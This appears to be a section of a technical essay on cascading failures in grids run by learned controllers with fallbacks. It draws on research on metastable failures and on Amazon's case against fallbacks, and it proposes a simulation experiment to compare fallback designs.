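### Cascades that continue after their cause has gone

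A cascade can also last much longer than the event that started it. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) describe large computer systems that stay in a failed state after the trigger has passed, even though there is no hardware fault or software bug. They observe that the root cause is often a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable. Their examples were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues looked for such failures in the public incident reports of many organizations.

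Brooker (2021) describes a typical case. A spike in load creates a queue, and clients give up waiting and send their requests again. The servers are then fully busy answering requests that nobody is waiting for any more. The robotaxis in the earlier queue example were stuck in a similar way after the power came back.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. A surge of 15 requests a second lasted ten minutes. When the queue had room for 150 requests, the server was still overloaded long after the surge. When it had room for only 35, the server recovered.

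The difference comes from how long each queue takes to clear. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, but clients wait only 5. Every request then times out, and with five retries each, 5 requests a second can become 30. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time. The longer queue still looks more reliable because it turns fewer requests away.

This can take the form of oscillation as well as overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to components that destabilize one another as each stabilizes itself. In one case, the number of active servers at a large gaming platform kept oscillating. Fallbacks could produce a similar oscillation in a grid. Data centers that disconnect protect their own equipment but raise the grid's voltage. When they all reconnect, they lower it again, which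 can make them disconnect once more.

Other remedies are sometimes better than adding capacity. In the retry example that Farahbakhsh and colleagues analyze, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It also disappears, without the extra wait, if the server handles new requests before retries. More generally, they advise postponing destabilizing actions until the whole system is stable, and then taking them tentatively.

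For a fallback, this suggests that staggered returns should begin only after the whole region has settled, and that operators should stop them if the voltage starts to change. This advice is harder to apply to the failover itself, because the solar inverter had only about 9 milliseconds to switch, far too little time to check the state of the rest of the grid.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

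AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* goes further and argues that Amazon should almost never use fallbacks. It uses "failover" to mean sending the same task to another copy of a service, and "fallback" to mean using a different mechanism to get the same result. Switching from a neural network to a droop controller would therefore count as a fallback.

The main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started to show shipping speeds for every product, sometimes 25 or more on a page. The information came from a supply chain database that was too slow for so many queries, so each web server cached the answers. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

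This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database directly, and it locked up. The whole website went down because its servers were waiting for the database, and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped because they depended on it too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds. The case involved no learned controller, but it is the clearest example of a fallback making a cascade larger.

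Amazon's argument against fallbacks rests on general problems, not only on one accident. Fallbacks are hard to test because the conditions that trigger them are hard to reproduce. They run so rarely that a bug can stay hidden for years. They also add load when the system can least handle it. Amazon also asks why a backup that is good enough for an emergency shouldn't be used all the time. Engineers would often do better to spend the same effort making the main system more reliable.

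Some of this does not carry over to physical control. A web server can return an error and let the caller try again later, but an inverter always needs something to control it, because stopping is itself a failure for its neighbors. The droop controller is slower than the neural network, which is a good reason not to use it all the time, but it is useful as a backup because it has a safety proof and needs no shared database. The neural network is also harder to make more reliable, because nobody can prove much about it.

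The point about testing does apply to the grid experiments described earlier, because they tested one agent at a time. A test of one web server in 2001 would not have revealed the problem, since one server's queries could not overload the database.

### Tested, staggered and within capacity

Amazon's article also answers much of its own argument by recommending that an essential fallback run as often as possible in normal operation, so that engineers find its faults before an emergency. If each of 1,000 inverters ran on its backup for one minute a week, that would make 52,000 tests a year. If all of them succeeded, the chance that the backup fails when called in ordinary conditions would be below about 0.006 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

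These tests do not show what happens when all 1,000 switch together. To find out, the engineer has to add up what the backups would need from shared resources in an emergency and compare the total with what would be available then. Robotaxis, for example, share a limited number of remote assistants. Before 2001, Amazon could have compared the number of queries its website generated with the number the database could handle. It had built the caches because the database was too slow, so it had the necessary information.

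Staggering the switch to a fallback makes the change less abrupt, but Amazon's database would have been overloaded however gradually the servers switched to it, because the caches stayed broken. Only a capacity check shows whether the system can cope once every unit has switched.

Isaacs and colleagues offer a practical way to carry out such checks. They first use a simple mathematical model, which runs in seconds, to find risky settings. They then test those settings in a more detailed simulation, which takes minutes, and in an emulation on real cloud infrastructure, which takes hours. The last step is a stress test of the real service. A grid modeler could similarly use a branching model to find risky settings and a power-flow simulation to test them, which would avoid running the slower simulation on thousands of harmless cases.

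With these precautions, a well-designed fallback should avoid most of the harm in Amazon's example. The precautions do little about detectors that all miss the same error, because regularly testing the backup does not test whether a detector would have triggered it.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

No cascade simulation from 2025 or 2026 seems to include a large number of learned controllers with imperfect fallbacks. The closest work covers parts of the problem. The Grid2Op studies use learned controllers and a realistic grid, but one agent usually controls the whole grid, and some experiments stop at the first loss of supply. The distributed Simplex microgrid has several decision modules but only four inverters. Isaacs and colleagues simulated failures spreading through up to three dependent computer services, but without learned controllers.

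A direct test would run the same grid through the same disturbances in five versions:

1. No fallback.
2. An ideal fallback that catches every dangerous error, always works and does not disturb the neighbors.
3. A fallback with independent misses and a backup that sometimes fails.
4. The same fallback with the same average miss rate, but with detectors that sometimes all miss together.
5. The fallback from version 3, with the real change in power at each failover.

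The difference between versions 3 and 4 is the effect of shared misses alone, and the difference between versions 3 and 5 is the effect of the failovers on their neighbors. A further run should combine these effects, since a real system would have both.

For each version, the modeler should plot the share of disturbances that caused the loss of at least s sites, for every s from one upwards. If a fallback lowers this curve at large s, large cascades have become rarer. The sum of the curve's values equals the average cascade size. If the curve reaches zero well below the total number of sites, cascades may have a maximum size, though only a proof can establish one. The curves for two versions may also cross if a fallback makes small cascades rarer but large ones more common.

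The rarer the cascades are, the more runs the modeler needs. With the invented numbers, 10,000 runs would produce about 380 system-wide cascades in version 4. In version 3, the same number of runs would probably produce no cascade of even ten sites, and observing a hundred of them would take about four million runs. The modeler can reduce the number of runs needed by simulating more of the rare, severe disturbances and giving each one less weight in the results.

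For each run, the modeler should record failed sites and safe failovers separately, along with the largest net change in load and the recovery time. The modeler should repeat the experiment with the load increased until small cascades are as common as they were without a fallback. If the largest cascades are bigger than in version 1, the owners have lost the fallback's benefit by running the grid closer to its limit.
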